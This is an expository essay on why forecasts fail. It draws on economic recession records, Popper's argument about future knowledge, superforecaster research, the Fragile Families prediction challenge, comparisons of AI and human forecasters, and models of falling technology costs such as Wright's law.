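Another repair, differencing, forecasts each change from the previous one, which removes the average from the formula. In the growth example, it gives the same forecasts as intercept correction. Hendry and Mizon tried it on Japanese exports between July 2008 and June 2011. Exports roughly halved within a year, though Hendry and Mizon describe the fall as more than 70% because they measured it in logarithms. The typical error was 0.124 for the original model and 0.098 for the differenced one, about a fifth smaller. But the differenced model overshot whenever exports changed direction during the crisis, and its errors in the calmer years before had been almost twice as large as the original's. According to Ericsson, simple methods of this kind were often more accurate than the Norwegian central bank's own model one year ahead, but less accurate three years ahead.

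All these corrections can be made only after the first error. A forecaster who wants to adjust sooner must base the adjustment on other evidence. The software described in *postshock* (2026) uses other series that have been through a similar shock, and Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, uses the 1970s. Early in 2021, professional forecasters and official bodies in the United States expected inflation of around 2 to 2.5% that year, but prices rose by about 7% from December 2020 to December 2021. Stevanović took the forecast of a simple model that missed the surge and added the errors the model had made in 1978 and 1979. The adjusted forecast was 6.83%, and actual inflation averaged 6.93%.

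He argues that a forecaster could have seen the resemblance in December 2020, when supply chains were strained, commodity prices were rising and interest rates were very low. But he chose those two years after he knew how 2021 had turned out. Anyone who had made the same comparison in early 2011, when commodity prices were also rising and interest rates were near zero, would have forecast high inflation that never came. In February 2021, people over 60, who could remember the 1970s, expected 4% inflation, while people under 40 expected 3%. But the older group had also expected more inflation than the younger group in the years before, when inflation was low.

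### The record on recessions

Recessions are the departures from average growth that matter most to users of economic forecasts. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It counted any year in which output fell as a recession, and 153 of the 1,306 country-years (12%) qualified. The forecasts in the table are averages of private forecasts for each country.

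| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms in the other 1,153 years | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 points |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 points |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 points |

Forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were practically the same. Those made in April of the year before each recession missed 147 of the 153 recessions, and those made in October of the recession year missed 40.

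A low count in the first row doesn't prove that forecasters are incompetent. If growth has a 30% chance of being −3% and a 70% chance of being 3%, the best single forecast is 1.2%, which misses the recession whenever one comes. A forecaster with good information would at least expect lower growth in countries heading for a recession. But in the first months of the year before a recession, forecasts for those countries were very close to the average for all countries and years. They began to fall below it only around the middle of that year.

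Forecasters missed booms in much the same way. Even in December of a boom year, their forecasts for that year were about 1.5 points too low. An and colleagues take this as some evidence, though not conclusive, that forecasters lack information rather than incentives, since fear of raising a false alarm would not explain why they also miss booms. The 153 recessions also provide far fewer than 153 independent tests, because 40 of them happened in 2009.

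Forecasters also lacked accurate information about the present. According to figures in Ericsson, the first official estimate of American growth in the last quarter of 2008 was 4.4 percentage points too high at an annual rate, and British estimates for the last three quarters of that year were 3 to 5 points too high. British statisticians had estimated figures that had not yet arrived by extending earlier patterns, so the same break that made the forecasts wrong also distorted the data forecasters used.

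The record has not clearly improved since. According to a column on the policy website VoxEU, a larger group of countries had 62 recessions in 2008 and 2009, and forecasters had predicted none of them as the previous year ended. By September 2009 they expected eight countries to be in recession in 2010, and were right about three. In January 2020 the IMF forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.3% that year, but the pandemic made it shrink by about 3%. In October 2022 economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* put the chance of an American recession within a year at 63% on average, and none came. According to Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?*, American economists in a long-running survey have raised only two false alarms, in 1988 and 2022. They have also identified eight real recessions, but usually after they had begun.

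### Popper's argument about future knowledge

Hendry thinks it is difficult, but not impossible, to foresee a break. The philosopher Karl Popper made a stronger claim about breaks that come from new knowledge. He was attacking historicism, the belief of Marx and others that history follows laws which let us predict its course. His argument, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), runs roughly as follows:

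1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can use scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people would dispute the first premise, though how much it matters depends on the subject. The number of 60-year-olds in 2060 depends mainly on births that have already happened, but the cost of treating their illnesses depends heavily on future medicine. Popper meant his conclusion to apply only as far as new knowledge affects events, and he thought economists could still test theories by predicting what would happen under given conditions.

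The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Popper wrote that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A scientist who could state next year's discovery now would already have made it. Popper also had an argument about machines. Suppose a machine has to predict what it will find out over the next year. If the only way to get the answer is to do the year's work, the answer will arrive too late to count as a prediction. A faster machine might predict the first machine's results, but then no machine could predict the faster one's results. For the same reason, a whole society of scientists and machines can't predict its own future discoveries.

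Nobody can know the content of a discovery before it is made, but it may still be possible to predict other things about it, such as when it will be made. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, nobody knew the order of the three billion letters in human DNA, but the planners expected to have it by 2005. They declared the sequence essentially complete in 2003.

Sequencing may have been too easy a case, because it was a large job with a known method. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes predicted a discovery without knowing the method. He calculated that the world would run short of wheat by the 1930s unless farmers had a new source of nitrogen fertiliser, and said that chemists would have to make it from the air. Fritz Haber demonstrated a practical way to do this in 1909, and a factory was using it by 1913. Crookes was right about the problem and that chemists would solve it, but he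 had expected them to use an electric arc powered by waterfalls. Factories did use that method for a while before Haber's replaced it.

People can also predict when a problem will be solved, but they may do it badly. According to a story told by the mathematician Carl Ludwig Siegel, David Hilbert said in a lecture around 1920 that he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The youngest people in the room might see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, he said, but none of them would see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. He had the order backwards. The third proof came in 1930, while he was still alive, the proof of Fermat's theorem came in the 1990s, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open.

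Sometimes people can even predict the content of a discovery, if the question has only a few possible answers. In a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch, 88% of respondents thought that P does not equal NP, which roughly means that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Nobody had a proof, and nobody could have written one down in advance, because that would have meant finding it. So Popper's second premise holds for things that people have to construct, such as proofs, theories and designs, but not for every fact about them.

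### Whether predicting the wheel means inventing it

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Stone Age, one person tells another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that consists of a radically new concept, since the prediction has to contain the concept. This was one of his four reasons why social life is unpredictable. The others were that people can't predict decisions they have yet to make, that they try to outguess one another, and that trivial accidents can have large effects.

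The story works because a wheel is so simple that a good description is nearly enough to build one. Most inventions need much more than a description. Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines about four centuries before anyone flew an aeroplane. In 1945 Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites that would stay above a fixed point on the equator, and the first one reached such an orbit in 1964. Both men had the concept but not the engines, materials and electronics needed to build it.

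A forecaster can also describe an invention by what it does. The Stone Age speaker could have predicted an easier way to move heavy loads without mentioning a rim or a hub, and that prediction would have been useful to a trader in stone. Crookes described an invention this way when he asked for nitrogen from the air. MacIntyre's argument therefore applies mainly to inventions that meet needs nobody has thought of, or whose effects depend on details of the design.

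An economist writing in 1965 might have guessed that banks would find new ways of passing on the risk of their mortgages, but could hardly have worked out which institutions would hold those risks, or why they would all stop lending at once in the financial crisis of 2008. By 2006, however, the securities that passed on the risk had existed for years, and investors were buying them in enormous quantities. Forecasters in 2006 failed to understand an invention that already existed, and neither Popper nor MacIntyre had shown that kind of failure to be unavoidable.

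### Inventors who misjudged their inventions

The effects of an invention are often hard to foresee even after it exists. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg collected examples in his essay *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996). Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer, expected his customers to be shipping companies, navies and others who needed to send messages where no wire could go. He did not foresee broadcasting to the public. The patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, were at first unwilling to apply for a patent on the laser because they saw no use for it in telephones.

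For several years the lawyers were right, because rain and fog block a laser beam in open air, making it a poor way to carry telephone calls. Lasers became useful for telephones only after 1970, when researchers produced glass fibres clear enough to carry light over long distances. In 1966 the best telephone cable under the Atlantic could carry 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, could carry about 40,000. To foresee this in 1960, the lawyers would have had to predict the invention of these fibres and also that lasers and fibres together would be cheaper than copper wire.

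Rosenberg thought such misjudgements were normal. New technologies start out crude and expensive, and their inventors usually have one specific problem in mind. Their value depends on later improvements, other inventions and what customers turn out to want. His explanation is convincing, but we can't use his examples to estimate how often inventors are wrong, because he picked them for being striking. Some inventors do foresee how their work will be used, as Haber did when he knew that farmers would want fertiliser. A fair test would list inventions from a given year and compare what each inventor said at the time with what happened.

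### Uncertainty without probabilities

Putting a probability on inventions nobody can foresee may seem pointless. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can't. An insurer doesn't know whose house will burn down, but can estimate the odds from records of thousands of similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to launch a new product has no earlier cases similar enough to do this. Knight thought profits exist because of this uncertainty. Businesses can insure against measurable risks and treat the premium as an ordinary cost, so only those who take on uncertainty can earn more than their costs, though they can also lose everything.

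John Maynard Keynes gave his own examples in a 1937 article, including the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the date at which a new invention would become obsolete. He wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating a probability for any of these: "We simply do not know." Hendry cites both economists when he says that some events are too unpredictable for anyone to assign them reasonable probabilities.

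The philosopher Frank Ramsey had already suggested an answer in the 1920s. A probability can measure how strongly a person believes something, and we can find it by offering bets. If someone will pay $30 but not $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a war, they are acting as if the chance of war were between 30% and 40%. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to launch the product, and that decision implies at least a rough view of the odds.

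People don't always bet that way. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 balls. The first contains 50 red and 50 black, and the second contains red and black in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether the winning colour is red or black. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because red and black would each need a chance below 50% in the second urn, but the two have to add up to 100%. So the difference Knight described affects what people choose, but this doesn't show that they would be wrong to treat each colour in the second urn as having a 50% chance.

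A more practical reply is that anyone can state probabilities for unique events and then check their calibration. Probabilities for a hundred different political events can be well calibrated even though nobody could have derived them from a table of similar cases. The same is true of inventions and discoveries if the question is clear enough to settle, such as whether anyone will publish a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2040. Forecasters can also allow for outcomes they haven't thought of by adding "something else" to a list of possibilities. If they give "something else" a 10% probability on every list and it happens 30% of the time over many lists, they know that they have been underestimating how often surprises occur.

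The reply has two limits. First, a forecaster can give "something else" the right probability, and so score well, without helping a government or a company know what to prepare for. Second, a good score is evidence about the next forecast only if the underlying process stays the same. Potter's range for American growth in 2008 was based on twenty years of recorded forecast errors, yet actual growth was far below it.

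## How much of the failure is the forecasters' own

Forecasters can avoid overconfidence even when events are unpredictable. Someone who knows only that governments of a certain kind fall in about one year out of ten can give each one a 10% chance of falling in a given year and be well calibrated, without knowing which will fall. When experts are often wrong about things they were certain of, at least part of the failure is their own.

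### Overconfident experts and outdated assumptions

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers more than 80,000 of their probability estimates on questions such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. About 15% of the outcomes that these experts called impossible did happen, and about 25% of those they called certain did not.

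On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gives all three answers the same chance, and worse than simple rules that extend recent trends. Hard questions could explain a low score, but the rules needed only public data, so the experts could have used them too. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had left out easy questions, on which experts would have looked better than the public. That is a fair defence of what experts know, but it doesn't excuse their overconfidence or explain why simple rules did better on the hard questions.

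In *Forecasting* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher compared several decades of American forecasts of population, output, energy use, transport and technology with what happened. He found that elaborate methods did little to improve accuracy. Most of the error came from a few core assumptions, which forecasters often kept long after evidence had contradicted them. Ascher called this assumption drag. In the 1940s, for example, many demographers went on assuming small families after the baby boom had begun.

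American electric utilities were also slow to correct their forecasts in the 1970s. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7% a year for decades, doubling every ten years. After the oil price rise of 1973, growth fell to less than half that rate, but the utilities lowered their ten-year forecasts only a little each year. They ordered power stations for demand that never came and later cancelled many of them. A structural break explains the first of these bad forecasts. Some delay after that was reasonable, since nobody can tell from one year of slow growth whether the change will last, but the utilities were still forecasting too much growth years later.

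### Incentives and vague claims

Some forecasters may have more accurate forecasts than the ones they publish. If ten economists have the same information and all forecast 2% growth, none of them stands out if they are right. An economist who forecasts 4% will probably be wrong, but will get all the attention if growth is high. David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum found in 1999 that independent consultants, who gain most from publicity, strayed further from the consensus than economists at banks and industrial companies.

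Other forecasters have reasons to follow the crowd. Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon reported in 2000 that young share analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, and that the young analysts stayed closer to the consensus.

People who care mainly about winning may exaggerate their forecasts even under a scoring rule that rewards honesty. Suppose a competitor thinks an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5%. In the 95% of cases where the event doesn't happen, the competitor's Brier score, where lower is better, is almost zero instead of 0.0025. The rare misses raise the average by more than these cases lower it, so it worsens from 0.0475 to 0.0495. But someone who wants to finish first may accept that risk. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, suspect that the best competitors in a large forecasting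 tournament exaggerated in this way shortly before questions closed, though they can't be sure of the motive.

Vague wording lets forecasters avoid being wrong. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Such a forecast could not be shown to be wrong whether or not the attack came, so the analysts could learn nothing from the outcome.

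Accuracy figures can also mislead if the question is too easy. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) criticise a claim that a model could predict "viral" Twitter posts with high accuracy, because the model only had to predict whether a post would pass a certain number of shares. In their own data, fewer than 3% of posts reached ten shares, so a model that always predicted fewer than ten would be right more than 97% of the time.

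### What superforecasters do better

Between 2011 and 2015 a research agency of the American intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament that used Brier scores and clear questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011 (it did not). Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of thousands of volunteers, the Good Judgment Project. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a tutorial on probability and some to teams whose members could challenge one another's forecasts. At the end of each year they named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and let them work together.

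In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner reported that about 70% of superforecasters, who had ranked in the top 2% of forecasters one year, stayed in the top 2% the next. If their ranking had been due to luck alone, only about 2% would have stayed. Working with other superforecasters may have helped, but they must have had some lasting skill to begin with.

Satopää and colleagues compared forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled, scoring them so that lower was better. The status quo changed in about 20% of cases, so someone who gave every change a 20% chance would have scored about 0.16. A constant guess of 10% or 30% would have scored 0.17. Untrained individuals scored 0.19, worse than any of these constant guesses. Superforecasters scored 0.08, so more than half of the untrained forecasters' error was avoidable.

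To find out where the advantage came from, they divided error into bias, noise and missing information. Suppose a forecaster has to give the chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.19 |
| Also learns the result of the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.13 |
| Wrongly thinks heads has a 60% chance | 36% | 0.20 |
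| Mistakes another coin's toss for the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |

The second forecaster has more information. The third is biased, because their forecasts are too high on average. The fourth starts from the same forecasts as the second but adds variation unrelated to the outcome. This variation, called noise, does more harm here than knowing nothing about the tosses.

Relative to untrained individuals, less noise improved superforecasters' scores by 23.5%, less bias by 15.0% and more information by 8.1%. About half of their advantage therefore came from consistency. These shares are rough, because the figures imply a modelled score of about 0.25 for the untrained group instead of 0.19. Less noise was also the largest source of improvement from both training and teamwork. The training tutorial was meant to correct biases, but it improved individuals' scores almost entirely by making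 their forecasts less erratic.

This is good evidence against ordinary forecasters, because they alone are responsible for the noise in their forecasts. Noise is also easy to reduce. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that averaging several people's forecasts improves accuracy almost entirely by removing noise.

According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Few of the tournament's questions covered events more than a year away, so its results are weak evidence about forecasts of technology or growth over decades.

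### The Fragile Families Challenge

The strongest evidence that better forecasters would not help much comes from a study of American children. Since around 2000, the Fragile Families study had followed thousands of families in large cities, interviewing parents, teachers and the children themselves. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, invited teams of researchers to use these data to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The data covered 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine, with 12,942 variables on each family. The teams also received the age-15 outcomes for half of the families, to train their models.

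None of the 160 teams made accurate predictions. Salganik and colleagues measured accuracy by R², which is 0 for someone who predicts the average for every child and 1 for perfect predictions. The best models reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average. A simple model with four variables, including the mother's education, did almost as well as the best entries and better than many of the others.

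Real forecasters face a harder task than these teams did. The teams had outcomes for other children of the same age in the same years, so no structural break could come between the cases they learned from and those they predicted. The questions were also clear, and the teams had no reason to exaggerate or follow the crowd.

The teams used many methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. All the teams had trouble predicting the same children, especially those whose grades were unusually high or low. This suggests that the data limited their accuracy, although the teams could also have shared the same weakness.

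### Irreducible error and learning error

A standard formula separates these possibilities. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, applied it to the Fragile Families results. Let X be everything the forecaster knows about a case, f(X) the prediction and Y the outcome. Then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

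The left side is the average squared error. The first term on the right is the irreducible error, the variation in outcomes among cases that look identical to the forecaster. The second is the learning error, which arises when the prediction differs from the true average outcome for those cases.

Suppose half of the children with a certain set of survey answers have a grade average of 3.5 and the other half 2.5. The best prediction for all of them is 3.0. Everyone is half a point away from that prediction, so the irreducible error is 0.5², or 0.25. If a model predicts 2.8, it is 0.2 below the true average, which adds a learning error of 0.2², or 0.04, and brings the total to 0.29.

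A better method or more children to learn from can remove only the 0.04. Removing any of the 0.25 requires new information, such as a survey question that distinguishes the two groups. But extra questions can also increase the learning error. The more answers a model uses, the fewer children share any combination of them, and the harder it is to estimate each group's average. The Fragile Families teams learned from only 2,121 children with known grades, so their poor results can't simply be treated as irreducible error.

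To find out what the survey had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school and had moved to the basement that term, where he played video games until his mother noticed. Another child, Bella, did badly at school after her father died. A survey at age nine could not have recorded either event.

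The interviews also turned up things that a survey could have recorded, such as one girl's unusually important friendships. But they didn't reveal any small set of missing questions that would have made most children predictable. Because people can easily explain any result afterwards, Lundberg and colleagues kept each family's main interviewer from knowing the predicted and actual grades. Even so, interviews can only identify possible sources of error, not measure how much error each one causes.

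Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object that calling such errors "irreducible" makes them sound permanent, although better data may one day make life outcomes easy to predict. But information that may exist in thirty years is no use to someone deciding now which families need help.

### The spread of online posts

Martin and colleagues had far more data, 852 million Twitter posts with links from February 2015. They tried to predict how often users would share each post, using only information available before anyone had shared it. Their best model explained 42% of the variation, or 48% when they kept only posts for which they had complete information. A model that used only how well the user's earlier posts had done was almost as good, and adding details of the content helped little.

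They argue that much of the remaining variation is chance, because a great deal of extra information improved the predictions so little. This evidence is suggestive, but they concede that some missing variable might do better, so they also simulated posts spreading through an artificial network of 7 million users. There they could give a forecaster perfect knowledge of the network and of each post's appeal. Predictions could then be much better than on Twitter, but small mistakes about a post's appeal made them much worse. The Music Lab experiment, with real listeners, also suggests that early chance can strongly affect which songs become popular.

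*Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, 2014) found that the growth of shared photos on Facebook became more predictable as more people shared them. Martin and colleagues reply that predicting from early sharing is a different task, much like predicting a film's total earnings after its opening weekend. That prediction may help a cinema decide how long to show the film, but it doesn't help a studio decide which film to make.

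### AI systems as forecasters

Comparing AI forecasts with human ones is another way to find out how much error can be removed. If forecasts fail mainly because people are biased, erratic or short of time, systems without these weaknesses should make much smaller errors.

The most direct comparison of human and AI forecasters is ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI systems on two kinds of questions. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or forecast events. A program generates "dataset" questions from databases, for example about share prices or economic figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) gave superforecasters a score of 0.081 on an adjusted Brier scale, ahead of every AI model. The institute's later *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 points, or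 about a year of AI progress.

By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had almost disappeared. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and the leading one, from Cassi AI, was slightly ahead on market questions.

The humans had answered their questions in 2024, however, so the two groups faced different questions, and the comparison depends on an adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes this criticism. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the criticism is correct, and the Forecasting Research Institute makes it too. The human sample was also small for market questions. *The copier line*, an analysis of the scoring code, notes that 57 market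 questions count as much towards the superforecasters' overall score as 521 dataset questions.

The forecasting platform Metaculus gives the same questions to its professional forecasters and AI "bots". *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the best bots has done against a team of professionals. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score per question |
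|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. The earlier figures are also uncertain. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a 95% confidence interval of −28.6 to −11.4 for the second quarter of 2025, but even the upper end is well below the two results from 2026. In the summer of 2026, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. In the separate Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in September. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, calls such wins closer to exhibition results than to strict comparisons.

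AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters, but no one has yet shown that they do much better. Both may be close to the irreducible error. Or the systems may share human weaknesses because they read the same news and learned from human writing, much as the Fragile Families teams may have shared weaknesses with one another. If the systems' forecasting scores stopped improving for several years while they kept improving at other tasks, that would be better evidence of a limit.

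Some of the improvement comes from information that was always available but took too long to gather. The forecaster in *Telling the Future* says an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For a question about Ethiopia, one system read election results in Amharic. An ordinary forecaster without that information might have blamed chance for an error caused by lack of time.

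### Forecasts of scientific advances

AI systems seem to do much worse at forecasting science. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions made from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. The models were right about half the time, no better than guessing, when asked whether a particular result would appear by a given date. On questions that asked them to choose the method behind an advance from four options, the best model, GPT-5.4, was right 79% of the time.

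The models did poorly when they had to propose a method. Their proposals were often feasible, but GPT-5.4's scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they resembled what the scientists did. This fits the limit on Popper's argument described earlier, because it is easier to recognise the content of a discovery among a few possible answers than to work it out in advance.

The other results are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 49.1% of the yes-or-no questions about advances made after its training data ended, and only 50.3% of those about earlier advances, which it might have read about. If a model can't answer a question about the past, its failure on a similar question about the future is little evidence of poor foresight. Many questions concerned very specific findings, such as how two new drugs would affect morphine's action in mice.

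The models also tended to predict dates that were too late, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4. But the test included only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a forecaster correctly expects half of all proposed advances to take more than two years. The test leaves out the slow ones, so the forecaster looks too pessimistic about the rest. Some of the models' apparent pessimism may therefore come from the choice of questions. However, Wu and colleagues found that letting the models search older publications improved their answers, so part of the error was removable.

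### How to measure the removable error

To separate irreducible error from learning error directly, researchers would have to replay the same situation many times, which they can do in a computer game. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test AI forecasters. Suppose one player wins 30% of the replays from a saved position and a forecaster gives that player a 50% chance. The average squared error is 0.25, of which 0.21 is irreducible and 0.04 is the forecaster's own. Researchers can also change one decision in the saved game to see its effect, which lets them check conditional forecasts.

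AI systems could be used to test indirectly whether forecasters could have done better, even though nobody can rerun an economy. Researchers could train a system only on text and data from before 2007 and ask it to forecast growth in 2008. They could repeat this for the other recessions that economists missed, using only information available at the time. If the system's forecasts were clearly better than those made at the time, that would show that forecasters had failed to use information they had. Poor forecasts would be weaker evidence that the information was missing, because a better system might still find it in the same data.

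## Why technology trends can be forecast better than inventions

People can sometimes forecast a trend in technology even when they can't predict the inventions behind it. In 1956 solar panels cost about $1,900, in 2013 dollars, for each watt they could produce in full sunlight. In 2013 they cost $0.82. Much of that fall came from inventions that, if Popper was right, nobody could have described in 1956. Yet from 1980 onwards the price fell about 10% a year on average, steadily enough for people to make useful forecasts by extending the trend.

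### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar panels. They assumed that the logarithm of each cost follows a simple rule:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year. The noise is different every year, averages zero and has a standard deviation of K. Its effects last, so a breakthrough that makes a product unusually cheap this year also lowers the starting point for every later year.

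To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond start from today's cost and extend the average change over the last m years. The forecast can go wrong because new noise accumulates, and because m years of data give only a rough estimate of the drift. For a forecast τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from adding up τ independent shocks, each with variance K². The second comes from the error in the estimated drift, which has variance K²/m. The forecaster applies the same mistaken drift for τ years, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ².

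Suppose the logarithm of a cost has a yearly drift of −0.10 and yearly noise of 0.15, and the forecaster has 20 past changes to learn from. The central forecast for ten years ahead is e^(−1), or 37% of today's cost. The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/20), or about 0.34, so the standard deviation is 0.58. The cost in ten years therefore has about a two-thirds chance of being between e^(−1.58) and e^(−0.42) times today's cost, or between 21% and 66% of it.

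| Years ahead | Central forecast, as share of today's cost | Two-thirds range | Chance that the cost has fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 78–106% | 74% |
| 5 | 61% | 42–88% | 91% |
| 10 | 37% | 21–66% | 96% |
| 20 | 14% | 5–35% | 98% |

As the horizon grows, the forecaster becomes less certain of the exact cost but more certain that it will be lower than today's. The expected fall grows in proportion to time, while the accumulated noise grows only with the square root of time, because good and bad years partly cancel out. After one year, the expected fall of 0.10 is smaller than the typical noise of 0.15. After ten years, the expected fall is 1.0 and the typical noise is only 0.47.

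Share prices also follow something like a random walk, but traders remove most of the predictable drift, which they can't do to the cost of solar panels.

The calculation assumes that the shocks are fairly independent, because otherwise they won't cancel out. It also assumes that the drift stays the same, which rules out a structural break.

### How the model did on past data

To test the model, Farmer and Lafond picked various past dates and, using only the costs from the six years before each one, forecast the cost in every later year in the record. This gave them 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size.

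Farmer and Lafond got a better match by assuming that good years tend to follow good years, so that the noise cancels out more slowly. In the example above, this widens the ten-year range from 21–66% to 17–80%. The chance that the cost has not fallen after ten years rises from 4% to 10%. However, they chose the strength of the link between years to fit the errors, and the individual cost records suggested a weaker link. This makes the match less impressive than if they had fixed the strength beforehand.

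Forecasts also improved with more years of data, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest history that could be tested on a reasonable number of technologies. If the drift had often changed, old data would have been misleading and a short history would have worked better. Some of the records do contain breaks, but apparently too few to make the trends useless.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of an aeroplane depends on how many the manufacturer has already built. According to Wright's law, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total ever produced doubles. For solar panels, the fall is about 23%.

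*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared Wright's law with a simple time trend on 51 technologies. The Wright's law forecasts used the actual later production figures, an advantage like the one Meese and Rogoff gave exchange-rate models, but they were only slightly better than the time trend.

The two methods give similar forecasts because production of most of these technologies grew at a fairly steady rate. In the solar data, the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year, and the logarithm of the price fell by 0.38 for each unit of that rise. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 0.121 a year, the same as the time trend.

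The difference matters more to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels. If production itself lowers costs, subsidies can make panels cheaper sooner, but if costs fall with time regardless, the government could wait. Past data can't easily show which is true, because people also buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Wartime production is a better test, since armies order weapons because they need them, whatever the price. A study of the Second World War described in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) indicates that extra demand did lower costs, though Wright's law and a time trend predicted costs about equally well.

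The two methods will also give different forecasts once the growth of solar power slows. Baumgärtner and Farmer's time trend implies that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Wright's law implies $12 to $15 under plausible scenarios of slower growth.

### Solar power and the official scenarios

In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected in its main scenario that the world would have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The agency says its scenarios show what would follow from given policies, so some of the error may come from policies that changed. But policy changes are a weaker excuse for scenarios that were too low year after year.

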